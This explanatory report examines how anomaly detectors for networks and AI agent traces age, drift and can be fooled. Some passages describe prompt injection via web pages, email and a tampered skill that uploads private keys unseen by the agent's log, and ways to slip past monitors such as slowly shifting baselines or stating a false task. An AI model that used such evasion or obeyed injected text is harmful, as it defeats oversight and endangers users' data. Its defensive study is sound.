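### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

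In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) tested how well anomaly detectors work on traffic recorded years after their training data. They used traffic that Kyoto University recorded from November 2006 to December 2015 at 348 honeypots (machines that imitate ordinary computers to attract attackers). They trained eleven detection methods on data from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other data from those years, on data from 2011 to 2013, and on data from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the AUC of four of the methods.

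| Method | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Autoencoder (compresses and rebuilds each record) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Deep SVDD (learns a compact region around ordinary records) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Transformer (predicts hidden fields) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

An AUC of 0.28 is much worse than guessing. An analyst who started with the highest scores would probably have found fewer attacks than one who picked connections at random. The best of the eleven methods reached only 0.50 in the last two years.

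Dragoi and colleagues trace part of the collapse to DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Its share jumped from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. They also found that the attacks of 2014 and 2015 resembled the harmless traffic of the training years, which the detectors had learned to treat as normal. Anomaly detectors can catch attacks they have never seen, but they can miss ones like these.

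The transformer's ability to recognise harmless traffic declined slowly for years and then dropped suddenly. A company that watched only the slow decline would have had no warning of the drop. The transformer also had a weakness shared by any detector with a fixed vocabulary. If such a detector replaces all unfamiliar values with a single "unknown" token, that token becomes easier to predict as unfamiliar values become more common, so unusual data can look more normal.

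These results probably overstate how fast a detector on an ordinary network would age. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so 89.5% of the connections were attacks, and the harmless remainder was not typical office traffic. Each sequence given to the transformer was the 14 fields of a single connection, so the experiment does not show how models that learn the order of connections age.

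### Sequence models on changing logs

Han and colleagues used DeepLog, an LSTM that predicts the next entry in a computer's log and raises an alarm if the actual entry is not among the nine most probable. In one experiment, it monitored a supercomputer over 214 days. Without updates, its F1 score fell from 0.74 at the first check after training to 0.42 at the third, mainly because the order of log entries changed.

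Dragoi and colleagues had also examined system logs for their benchmark but rejected them because they saw no clear drift. The two teams may have looked at different logs. Another possible explanation is that the order of entries in a log can drift, which affects a sequence model, even when the log's overall contents are fairly stable.

A second test, on the control systems of a Chinese power grid, covered tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks. An analyst checked the alarms, and Han and colleagues report how many were false for three representative devices.

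| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after an update in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | not updated |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and their file transfers had changed greatly. On device C, a system update around week 9 had changed the order in which services started. This single routine update multiplied false alarms by about 45, even though Han and colleagues describe the equipment as relatively stable. The last column does not show whether the updated detectors had become worse at finding real attacks, because nobody knew how many the logs contained.

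### Ways to update a detector

The easiest remedy is to keep the model unchanged and recompute the threshold from recent sessions. In the normal distribution example, this brings the false positive rate back to 0.1%, but the detector catches less misuse. Suppose misuse scores average four standard deviations above the old harmless mean, with the same spread. The original threshold catches 82% of misuse sessions. If harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation and misuse scores don't change, the new threshold catches only 66%.

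With a rolling window, the company regularly replaces the baseline itself, for example by retraining every week on the last four weeks of activity and discarding anything older. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS gives no test results for these periods. A four-week window also drops quarterly activity before it recurs, so the accounts department would look anomalous at the end of every quarter.

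Retraining on a schedule ignores whether anything has changed. Han and colleagues' own method, OWAD, first tests for drift and then asks people to label a small number of samples. It has four steps:

1. Convert each score into a rank among old harmless scores. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the old samples looked less normal.
2. Sort the old and new values into bins and measure how far the two histograms differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then shuffle the old and new samples together many times. If random shuffles rarely produce so large a difference, the activity has probably drifted.
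3. Find a set of samples that reproduces the new histogram, with as many old samples and as few new ones as possible. People label only the new ones and remove any attacks.
4. Retrain on this set, with a penalty for changing parts of the model that still matter.

The divergence in the second step is the sum, over all bins, of P × ln(P/Q), where P and Q are the shares of the two histograms in that bin. It is zero if they are identical. The penalty in the last step changes what training minimises:

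new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ Ωᵢ (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

Ωᵢ is large if weight i is important for old activity that is still normal, so training barely changes that weight. Weights that mattered only for obsolete activity can change freely. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the supercomputer experiment, the choice of retraining data evidently mattered more than retraining itself. Each method could use labels for at most 30% of the samples set aside for updating. At the third check, the outdated detector produced 6,585 false alarms. Ordinary retraining on old and new samples reduced them only to 6,213, while OWAD reduced them to 2,519 and missed slightly fewer real anomalies. Another method, which learned from the detector's mistakes one by one, increased false alarms to 7,369.

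The drift test can miss a rise in false alarms. This may have happened with device A, whose false alarms rose from 14 to 79 while the test found no drift. Some of that rise may reflect more log entries, but the test compares all scores, so it can easily miss a change among the most extreme ones. Suppose the old ranks fill ten bins equally, and the share of sessions above the threshold grows from 0.1% to 0.5%. The most anomalous bin then grows only from 10% to 10.4%, and the divergence is about 0.00009. If that bin had doubled to 20%, the divergence would be 0.044. With a few thousand sessions, the growth to 10.4% would look like chance even though false alarms had increased fivefold, so a company should also count its alarms.

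Newer methods are designed to reduce the labelling further. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) presents DriftXpert, which limits labelling to samples that have drifted. In one company's network, about 3% of sampled flows (1,357 of 42,875) had drifted from one month to the next. DriftXpert's average recall was 84% in one test scenario and 82% in another, so some drifted samples would go unlabelled.

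*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a system that updates without manual labels. It labels new samples by how closely they resemble an average normal sample, then retrains on those labels. It uses a copy of the old model to guide the new one, so that samples that looked alike before still do. Its F1 score was up to 11.72% better than OWAD's. But the system needs labelled attacks for its initial training, and about 98% of the normal samples in its 2019 test data were synthetic. Self-labelling is also risky for detecting new kinds of misuse, because if the system labels one as normal, the next version will be trained on that wrong label.

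Giving each customer group its own baseline handles changes in the mix of customers. If programmers and other customers each have a threshold that flags 0.1% of their own harmless sessions, the overall false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% however many programmers join. Han and colleagues took this approach with power grids, using one detector per device. Separate baselines do not help when a whole group changes its behaviour, and each is built from less data than a shared baseline would be.

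### The retraining dilemma

A fixed baseline eventually becomes outdated, but one that always updates can come to treat misuse as normal if it grows slowly. Suppose the fraudster with the invented heirs sends ten letters to lawyers in the first week and 10% more each week after that. The detector raises an alarm when a week's count is more than 50% above the average of the previous four weeks. Each count is only about 26% above that average, so the detector never raises an alarm, even though the account is sending roughly 1,400 letters a week after a year.

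A baseline fixed at the first week's ten letters would have raised an alarm after five weeks. It would also have flagged an honest probate firm growing at the same rate, and would have kept flagging it every week after that.

If the company left every session that raised an alarm out of retraining, the museum chemist's pigment project would never enter the baseline and would keep causing false alarms. Misuse that raised no alarm would still enter. Human labelling, as in OWAD, keeps out only what the labellers recognise, and a labeller who reads the inheritance letters one at a time might approve them all.

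Keeping both a recent baseline and an older one is a better compromise. The recent one detects sudden changes, and the older one shows which accounts' activity has changed a lot over time. Most of those accounts will have changed for legitimate reasons, so the older baseline is more useful for choosing what people review each month than for raising alarms. Attackers who know that a baseline updates can also generate activity designed to shift it.

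### When an AI system changes overnight

AI logs are more like Device C than like Kyoto, where changes were slow. A new model, tool, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or agent framework can change what every agent does within hours, even when customers' requests stay the same. For example, a new model may need half as many tool calls for the same task, and a detector trained on the old pattern will then rate all its traces as unusual.

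*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how a change in normal activity affects a detector of agent failures. LumiMAS monitors applications in which several agents work together. It logs when each agent starts and finishes, every language model call and every tool call. One autoencoder reads 35 measurements for each agent's turn, including its duration, the number of tokens, failed tool calls and repeated actions. Another reads the language model's output, converted into vectors of 384 numbers. Both use LSTMs, so they take order into account. A third autoencoder combines the compressed representations from the first two, and the system raises an alarm when the error in reconstructing them is large.

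Solomon and colleagues trained the detectors on more than 2,000 harmless simulated runs of each application. They set the threshold with labelled examples of failures, which a defender against novel misuse would not have. Each test set contained 100 harmless runs and 100 with a failure. For comparison, they tested LogBERT, a transformer that reads only the sequence of event types. They also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to judge the agents' inputs and outputs. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

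| Failure | LumiMAS, combined | LogBERT | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65%, 12% | 42%, 41% | 21%, 6% |
| Biased answers | 65%, 33% | 89%, 87% | 93%, 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the request | 84%, 24% | 87%, 72% | 90%, 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94%, 6% | 97%, 5% | 97%, 87% |
| False documents in the agents' database | 61%, 65% | 86%, 40% | 89%, 30% |

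The sequence of event types was enough to detect the web page attack, which lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another. It helped little when the failure was in the content of a text. When the database contained false documents, the combined detector flagged more harmless runs than poisoned ones. Using a language model to review the alarms cut false positives by about 60% on average but slightly reduced detection.

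The researchers tested the detector on changed versions of a travel planner with three agents. In one version, they reworded an agent's description without changing its meaning. In another, they gave the agents a tool for checking the weather. They did not retrain the detector.

| Application | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% | 25% | 79% |
| Reworded description | 90% | 27% | 77% |
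| New weather tool | 100% | 89% | 50% |

The rewording made almost no difference. The false alarm rate rose from 25% to 27%, and two extra false alarms in 100 harmless runs could be chance. Adding a weather tool, an ordinary improvement to a travel planner, made the detector useless. Its detection rate was perfect, but it also flagged 89% of harmless runs. Those two figures imply a precision of about 53%, which doesn't match the published precision in that row, so one of the three numbers is probably wrong. The conclusion holds whichever one it is.

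Solomon and colleagues studied one application with one change of each type, so their results cannot show that new tools always cause trouble or that rewording never does. They also report results only at the old threshold, so it is unclear whether a new threshold would have been enough or whether harmless and faulty runs could no longer be separated without retraining.

Researchers built separate detectors for applications running on GPT-4o mini and on OpenAI's o3-mini; they did not move a trained detector from one model to the other. o3-mini produced shorter logs, and the signals that worked best differed between the two models. For biased answers, the detector that used the 35 measurements was right 59% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 81% with o3-mini. A company that replaces its model may therefore have to reconsider which signals to use, as well as what counts as normal.

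### A baseline for each version

Keeping a separate baseline for each model version avoids comparing a new model's behaviour with an old one's. But a new version has no history on the day of its release, when the company knows least about how people will use it. Training a detector takes little computing, and the combined LumiMAS model trains in less than five minutes on one graphics processor. Harmless traces are harder to get. An agent that runs 20 times a day needs 100 days to produce 2,000 of them, and if its developer adds a tool every month, the agent will always change before it has produced enough traces for a baseline.

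Even the threshold alone needs a good deal of data. Suppose a company sets it at the 99.9th percentile of the sessions collected so far, and that these are independent and all harmless. The true false positive rate will then lie in the following range nine times in ten:

| Sessions collected | Likely false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% to 0.16% |
| 100,000 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

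With 1,000 sessions, the threshold depends on the strangest one. A large AI company would collect 100,000 sessions of a popular model within minutes, but they would all come from the same time of day. A business with its own rarely used agent might never collect that many.

Versions can share a baseline if they behave alike. The company could score the new version's first sessions with the old detector and compare the scores and number of alarms with the old version's. If both match, as they nearly did after the rewording, it can keep the old baseline. If only the scores have changed, it can try a new threshold first and retrain when enough traces have arrived. AWS also advises matching anomalies to changes in models and configuration, which helps explain a sudden wave of alarms. But staff may then blame every alarm that week on the release, including one caused by a stolen key.

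Unlike the operators of device C, an AI company decides when its models change. Before a release, it could run a sample of past requests through the new model and build a provisional baseline from the traces. Tools that send messages or make payments would need harmless stand-ins. The sample would show only how the new model handles old requests, but customers and misusers also change what they ask for when a better model appears. One distiller, for example, redirected its traffic after a model release.

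## How agent actions differ from network flows

An agent's actions differ from network flows in at least five ways that matter to a detector.

| Property | Network flows | Agent actions | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A small set of protocols, ports and sizes | Open text, commands and code | Hurts, because many actions are new as text |
| What sets the order | Protocol rules | The task | Hurts, unless the detector takes the task into account |
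| Shape | An exchange between two addresses | Calls that branch out to tools and sub-agents | Hurts in a plain time-ordered log, can help if the log links each step to its cause |
| Content | Addresses and sizes | Often readable text | Mostly helps |
| Regularity | Services that behave much the same each time | A model whose outputs vary for the same request | Hurts |

Radford and colleagues used roughly 90 size tokens, which cover three protocols and sizes from one byte to two gigabytes, so the common tokens appear thousands of times. But an agent can write a command that nobody has written before. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a run in which an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. The trace mixes English reasoning, shell commands, Python code and raw tool output. A detector needs some way to treat differently written commands as the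 same event, and any such method discards some information.

The events also vary greatly in size. One Python snippet in that run connected to the citation database Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles, but it counts as a single action in the trace.

On a network, protocols dictate much of the order of events, such as an address lookup before a web connection. No similar rule makes an agent search a mailbox before it writes a letter. The task determines which actions make sense, and it often allows them in several orders. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. If a patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent can consult orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. A familiar order can also be wrong for the task, as when the agent makes the routine tool calls that send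 a patient to the ear, nose and throat department, but the patient has a painful foot.

Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries. If two sub-agents work at the same time and take five steps each, the ten steps can appear in the log in 252 different orders, depending on the sub-agents' speed. The work is the same in every case, but a sequence model would treat the differences in order as differences in behaviour.

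A defender can avoid this by linking each step to the one that caused it and scoring every branch separately. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns traces into graphs with such links, which show, for example, who delegated a task to whom. Flow records lack these links because they don't show why a computer opened a connection. But a detector that only scores branches separately can miss harm spread across two of them, as when one sub-agent reads a customer list and another sends an email.

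Readable content helps analysts a great deal, as the estate letters showed, but an agent's own log is less independent than a flow record. Radford and colleagues point out that separate hardware can collect flow records without the users of other machines noticing. Bühler and colleagues constructed a case in which the agent's log misses the attack. An agent loads a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts for one type of task. Somebody has added a line to the skill telling the agent to refresh a cache. The script behind that line uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then performs the check the user expects. The agent's log shows only one successful command. The operating system's records show a program opening the keys and connecting to the server, and a flow record would also show the connection. But if the agent runs on a customer's computer, the AI company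 will usually have neither kind of record.

### How much one agent varies

A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. Bühler and colleagues measured how much this changes an agent's behaviour by giving it 77 tasks, three times each. They recorded the commands it ran, the files it used and the hosts it contacted, and worked out each item's share of its type. They then compared pairs of runs:

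similarity = Σ min(share in run A, share in run B) / Σ max(share in run A, share in run B)

If one run makes 80% of its connections to one site and 20% to another, and a second run makes 60% and 40% to the same two sites, the similarity is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. The similarity is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the runs have no sites in common.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. Replacing one or two of the runs with runs of another task lowered the average to 0.30. Across three models, same-task sets were more similar than mixed sets in 92.2% of comparisons. That figure is high partly because the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most, so ordinary tasks would be harder to tell apart. The task evidently explains much of what an agent does, although much harmless variation remains.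 In three runs of the bibliography task with another model, the agent passed all the tests each time but called the download program curl 32 times in one run and never in the other two.

This variation limits how low surprisal can go, even with a perfect model. If an agent has 20 equally sensible next steps, a perfect model gives each a probability of 5%, which is a surprisal of 3.0 nats. On a network where the next flow is 90% predictable, the expected flow has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, so an event at 3.0 nats would look odd there, even though it is normal in the agent's trace.

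### A security test and a break-in

Suppose a defender codes agent traces the way Radford and colleagues coded flows, with the name of the tool in place of the protocol:

token = tool : floor(log₂(bytes of output))

The table applies this to two invented traces. In one, a consultant uses an agent to test a client's server, as agreed in a contract. In the other, an intruder uses the same kind of agent against a clinic.

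| Authorised test | Bytes | Break-in | Bytes | Token for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the client's server for open services | 3,100 | Scan the clinic's server | 2,700 | shell:11 |
| Fetch the login page | 18,200 | Fetch the login page | 21,000 | fetch:14 |
| Try a list of common passwords | 900 | Try a list of common passwords | 780 | shell:09 |
| Read a settings file to prove access | 5,400 | Read the patient list | 7,100 | read:12 |
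| Save the findings | 60 | Save the patient list | 48 | write:05 |

Any model that receives only these tokens must give both traces the same score, so every threshold flags either both or neither. More training data or a larger network would not change that.

The code leaves out the target, which was in the tool's input, and the stated purpose, which was in the request. It also doesn't distinguish a settings file from a patient list, or show whether the action was permitted, although the full log may not have shown permission either.

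One extra symbol in the token would restore part of this. If customers register the servers they are allowed to test, the token could be shell:11:registered for the consultant and shell:11:unregistered for the intruder. This takes little effort and would separate these two traces, but it would not identify misuse that differs from ordinary work in some other detail.

### The same traces as embeddings

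A text embedding keeps more of the content without requiring anyone to list the important details. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, usually of several hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions, which cosine similarity can then measure. These vectors are invented and much shorter than real ones:

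| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|
| "Scan the test server" | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 1.00 |
| "Probe the staging machine" | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.96 |
| "Book a train to Leeds" | (0.00, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 |

The first two texts share only one word, but their vectors are close. A defender can embed each request, tool input and output, then measure how far each new vector lies from its nearest neighbours in the baseline. Or the defender can group the vectors into a few hundred clusters and use the cluster numbers as tokens. The sequence model then computes surprisal as before, but the tokens represent meaning instead of size.

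Embeddings restore the target's name, the stated purpose and the contents of the files. The patient list and the settings file would have very different embeddings. A request that mentions a client's test and one that asks for a way into a clinic probably would too.

Embeddings also reflect harmless differences in language, tone or length, which can place a request far from the baseline. Some important details hardly move the vector. Changing two digits in a server's address can turn the consultant's test into an attack on a stranger, but the two texts look almost identical. "We have permission" and "we do not have permission" can also have similar embeddings. Unusual content has less effect on the embedding of a long text. If an embedding were a plain average of 50 sentences, a one-sentence hidden instruction would make up 2% of it. Similarly, a rare flow barely changes the mean surprisal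 of a long group.

Nor does an embedding restore permission, since the intruder can claim to have it too.

A compromise between bare tokens and whole texts is to convert each step into a small set of labelled facts. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this to check agents against the EU's data protection law. It turns messages and tool inputs into typed events, each labelled with the category of data and the purpose. *VIGIL* (2026) similarly converts tool calls in many formats into facts and checks written requirements against them. Labels like these would separate "read, settings file, security test" from "read, health data, security test", and the second combination might well be rare enough to raise an alarm. However, as with any fixed vocabulary, a new kind of misuse may fit none of the categories, or fit a harmless one.

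### Conditioning on the task

An agent's task determines which actions make sense, so a detector should account for the task when scoring them. Sequence models for networks estimate p(action | history), but for agents it is better to estimate p(action | history, task). Liu and colleagues similarly describe an agent as a policy that chooses its next action based on its history, objective and available tools.

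The clerk's invoices show the difference. Suppose that after a mail search for invoices, 40% of traces in the baseline come from requests to pay them and 60% from requests to list them. The next step is a payment in 75% of the first group and 0.1% of the second. Without the task, the two groups blend:

p(payment | history) = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.30

Without the task, a payment therefore looks ordinary, even if this clerk asked only for a list. Given the task, the payment has a probability of 0.001. The second row of the table shows the opposite disagreement, where the consultant's agent opens its session with a scan that looks unusual without the task but ordinary with it.

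| Request and action | Surprisal without the task | Surprisal with the task |
|---|---|---|
| List the invoices; the agent pays one | 1.20 (p = 0.30) | 6.91 (p = 0.001) |
| Test our server; the agent scans it | 7.60 (p = 0.0005) | 0.69 (p = 0.5) |

Conditioning on the task thus catches the overreaching agent and spares the consultant a false alarm.

To do this, a company has to store requests together with what they led to. *AgentGuard* (2026), a system for coding agents, records each case as a series of instructions, each paired with the execution that followed it. The company also needs enough examples of each kind of task. If 100,000 sessions were spread evenly over 5,000 kinds of task, each kind would have 20 sessions, far too few to estimate a probability of 0.001. The detector would have to pool similar tasks, perhaps by embedding the requests, and mistakes in pooling would cause false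 alarms.

The intruder can defeat the method by stating a false task. If they write "this is an authorised test of my own server", the scan has a surprisal of 0.69, the same as for the consultant. A detector that ignored the task would have flagged the scan at 7.60. So a lie can make a detector that takes the task into account worse than one that doesn't.

One safeguard is to score the request as well as the actions. By the chain rule of probability, the surprisal of a whole session is

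−ln p(task) − Σ ln p(action | history, task)

If only one session in 2,000 claims to be a security test, the first term alone adds 7.60 nats. Both the intruder and the consultant now attract attention, and telling them apart still requires evidence from outside the log.

A user may also state the harmful task openly. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes an insider who tells an update agent to install a security patch on all machines and clean up the firewall logs. The insider had no authority over those logs, but the agent's permissions allowed it to delete them. A model that conditions on the user's request would give this deletion a high probability, because the insider asked for it.

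To detect hijacked agents, the detector should take the task only from the account holder's request and should not treat text the agent read along the way as an instruction. Suppose an email tells the clerk's agent to forward the whole mailbox. If the detector receives the full text of the history, a good language model will predict that the agent may obey, and the forwarding becomes less surprising. OpenAI likewise advises businesses that run agents to assume that context is untrusted.

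### Building states from traces

A detector can summarise where an agent is in its work as a state, instead of predicting every action from a long history. One state might be "files changed, tests not yet passed". Two runs with different wording can pass through the same states, so the detector can count how often one state follows another.

*ProbGuard* (2025) builds states from the answers to yes/no safety questions chosen for a particular field. In an example with a household agent, 31 of 184 recorded steps from the state "in the kitchen, stove off" led to the state with the stove on, a probability of 16.85%. The number of questions has to stay small, because 20 of them allow about a million combinations of answers.

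*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records three kinds of variables at every tool call: the agent's goal, checkpoints such as whether the tests have passed, and running totals such as the number of steps. The program then builds a decision tree by choosing a series of yes/no questions about those variables, and each endpoint of the tree becomes a state.

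At each point, the program picks the question that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. It measures this by information gain, the reduction in entropy, where entropy is the average surprisal of the next tool:

gain = H(all snapshots) − Σ (share in the branch) × H(branch)

Suppose 50 of 100 snapshots come before an edit and the other 50 come before a commit, which saves the finished work. The entropy of the next action is 1 bit. Splitting the snapshots by whether the tests have passed gives two groups of 50, one with 45 commits and 5 edits, and the other with 45 edits and 5 commits. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the information gain from the split is 0.53 bits.

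The program then counts transitions. If tool a in state s led to state s′ in C(s, a, s′) of C(s, a) cases, then

P(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

The score of a run is the sum of the logarithms of its transition probabilities, which is its total surprisal with the sign reversed. A run is anomalous if its score falls too many standard deviations below the average of past runs. For example, three transitions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 give a score of −4.93. If past runs of that length average −1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 3.09 standard deviations puts the threshold at −4.29, so the run raises an alarm. During a run, the detector compares the first 10, 20 or 30 steps with the same number of steps from earlier runs, so that long runs are not flagged merely for their length.

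This score leaves out the agent's choice of tool. P(s, a, s′) measures how likely an outcome is once the agent has picked the tool. If the clerk's agent pays an invoice and the payment goes through, as 99% of payments do, the step adds only 0.01 nats, however unusual the choice to pay was. A defender could fix this by using the same counts to also score C(s, a) / C(s), the share of visits to state s in which the agent chose tool a.

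A more serious problem for finding misuse is that the tree picks only questions that help predict the next tool. In the security example, the question "does the customer own this server?" would be very useful for telling the consultant's agent from the intruder's. But both agents use the same tools in the same order, so the question has zero information gain, and the tree would never include it.

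The counts also give any transition that was never observed a probability of zero, which makes it infinitely surprising. Koohestani and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the model reflects only observed behaviour. As a result, an unfamiliar transition always triggers an alarm, even if it is only the first use of a harmless new tool.

Koohestani and colleagues tried the method on an agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 baseline traces from randomised operations and 1,000 test traces containing artificial anomalies. It detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an abnormal balance of reading and writing, but the check on balance also produced many false positives. They give no rates, but they suspect that some states combine different kinds of behaviour, and they plan to split such states automatically. The idea comes from software verification, where *A Counterexample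 Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes starting with a coarse model and refining it whenever it predicts a failure that the real system cannot produce. The prototype does not yet split states automatically. Its tree also cannot yet branch on the meaning of text, so a request in ordinary English has no influence on the states, although it is usually the best description of the task.

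Liu and colleagues use shorter units instead of states. Their method infers which tools depend on one another and which are interchangeable, then splits each trace accordingly. The trace for the patient with two complaints becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry, whichever came first. This removes harmless variation in order and lets the detector check the symptoms against each department separately.

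### RAND's advice on what to record

None of these methods can use information that the company didn't store. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, has a page on what to store, titled *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*. A prompt chain is a series of prompts in which the output of one feeds into the next. These records are meant to help detect misuse and near misses, and to support compliance with rules on technology that has both civilian and harmful uses.

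The page lists difficulties specific to AI, including prompts that vary and models that gradually degrade. It then refers readers to commercial monitoring products and two NIST documents, including *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It does not specify which fields to record, so a company could follow it and still store tool names without their inputs. The consultant and the intruder were indistinguishable because those inputs were missing.

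In a table, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* calls for logging in all four phases of a system's life (design, development, deployment and operation) but for anomaly detection only in the last two. A company that follows this advice will already have some traces when it turns on a detector, but they will mostly come from its own staff and tests, so they will be a poor baseline for customer behavior.

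To use the methods above, a company would need to add to RAND's headings. The log should separate the account holder's request from text the agent read later, and record each step with its inputs and a link to the step that caused it. It should also show on whose behalf the agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an attacker who takes over a purchasing agent through a minor tool and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because everything happens under the agent's trusted identity. OpenAI advises businesses to distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent and the task.

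Storing so much text conflicts with privacy. *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, a chapter of a security checklist for AI systems, recommends logging session and user identifiers, model and system prompt versions, and safety filter decisions, but not prompt or response content by default. It suggests storing a hash of the input instead, which is a short code calculated from the text. A hash reveals when two customers submit exactly the same prompt, which could expose a copied script. But changing one comma produces an unrelated hash, so hashes cannot show that two prompts are similar, and nobody can compute an embedding from them.

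### A general language model as the baseline

A general language model might make learning from logs unnecessary. It can already assign a probability to any text, including a tool call, and it has trained on far more text than any company's logs contain. It would also work on the first day of a new product, when there is no history.

A language model's probabilities measure how predictable a text is, and misuse is often very predictable. A phishing email imitates thousands of legitimate ones. Letters about invented heirs follow the conventions of legal correspondence, so a language model would assign them low surprisal. A chemist's notes on an obscure arsenic compound would have much higher surprisal.

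Random strings score even higher. A session identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters has 16 equally likely values at each position, so even a perfect model assigns it a surprisal of 32 × ln 16, or about 89 nats. The clerk's unrequested payment scored 6.91 nats. If the detector added up the surprisal of all the text, one identifier would contribute almost thirteen times as much as the payment.

Scoring an agent's actions with its own model is even less informative. An agent normally samples its actions from the model's probabilities, so most of them will score as likely. If an injected instruction succeeds by raising the probability of forwarding the mailbox to 95%, the forwarding has a surprisal of only 0.05 nats.

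A comparison of two models avoids some of these problems. The company trains one on its own logs and subtracts the general model's surprisal:

score = −ln p(text | company's logs) + ln p(text | general model)

The random identifier is equally hard for both models to predict, so it cancels out. This leaves text that is unusual for these customers in particular. The method still requires a baseline learned from logs, and harmless but unusual text, such as the customers' first request in Finnish, would also score highly.

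A general model may be more useful for judging choices than wording. Given the available tools and a request to list invoices, it could estimate how likely an agent is to make a payment, without any of the company's past traces. That could catch agents that go beyond the request, and hijacked ones if the model receives only the original request. It would not catch deliberate misuse, where each action follows from what the user asked for. To catch that, the detector has to judge the request itself, which may look harmless until it is compared with other requests from the same account or different ones.

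## Misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A detector that scored whole accounts could have caught the forty letters about invented heirs because they all came from one account. If the fraudster had sent each letter from a different account, the detector would have scored forty separate customers, each with one ordinary-looking request.

### Five units of aggregation

A company can group the events in its log in at least five ways.

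| Unit | What the detector scores together | Misuse that shows at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One prompt and what follows from it | Somebody asks outright for malware |
| Session | One conversation or agent run | An agent forwards a mailbox after reading a stranger's email |
| Account | All sessions under one login or API key | Forty letters about forty heirs |
| Organisation | All accounts of one customer | A thief uses several employees' keys in the same way |
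| Linked accounts | Accounts that seem to have one operator | Forty accounts send one letter each |

Logs usually record the first four, but the company has to infer the fifth.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of misuse that can't be seen in a single session. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Houze described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Many system administrators ask both questions, but the combination deserves a closer look.

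Even a whole organisation can be too small a unit to analyse when looking for misuse. The studio behind the fake dating apps spread its traffic over many throwaway organisations. It ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

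### What a larger unit gains and loses

Suppose harmless requests have suspicion scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the requests in some campaign average 0.2. That difference is far too small to show in one request. If a unit contains n independent requests, m of them from the campaign, the sum of the scores has a standard deviation of √n, so the campaign shifts the sum by

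shift = 0.2 × m / √n standard deviations

The table applies this to a campaign of 400 requests from 100 accounts, with a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless units of each size.

| Unit | Requests | From the campaign | Shift | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| One account | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| The 100 accounts together | 400 | 400 | 4.0 | 82% |
| The 100 accounts and other traffic | 10,000 | 400 | 0.8 | 1.1% |

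A detector that scored each request separately would raise an average of 0.8 alarms over the whole campaign and 0.4 over the same number of harmless requests, a difference nobody would notice. Detection works best by far when the unit being scored exactly matches the campaign, but a defender looking for novel misuse doesn't know the campaign's size or shape in advance.

Larger units also delay the alarm. At 20 requests a day, the campaign would run for about 12 days before it had an even chance of being detected, and by then it would be more than half finished. That delay may be acceptable for a slow fraud but not for a break-in that takes three hours.

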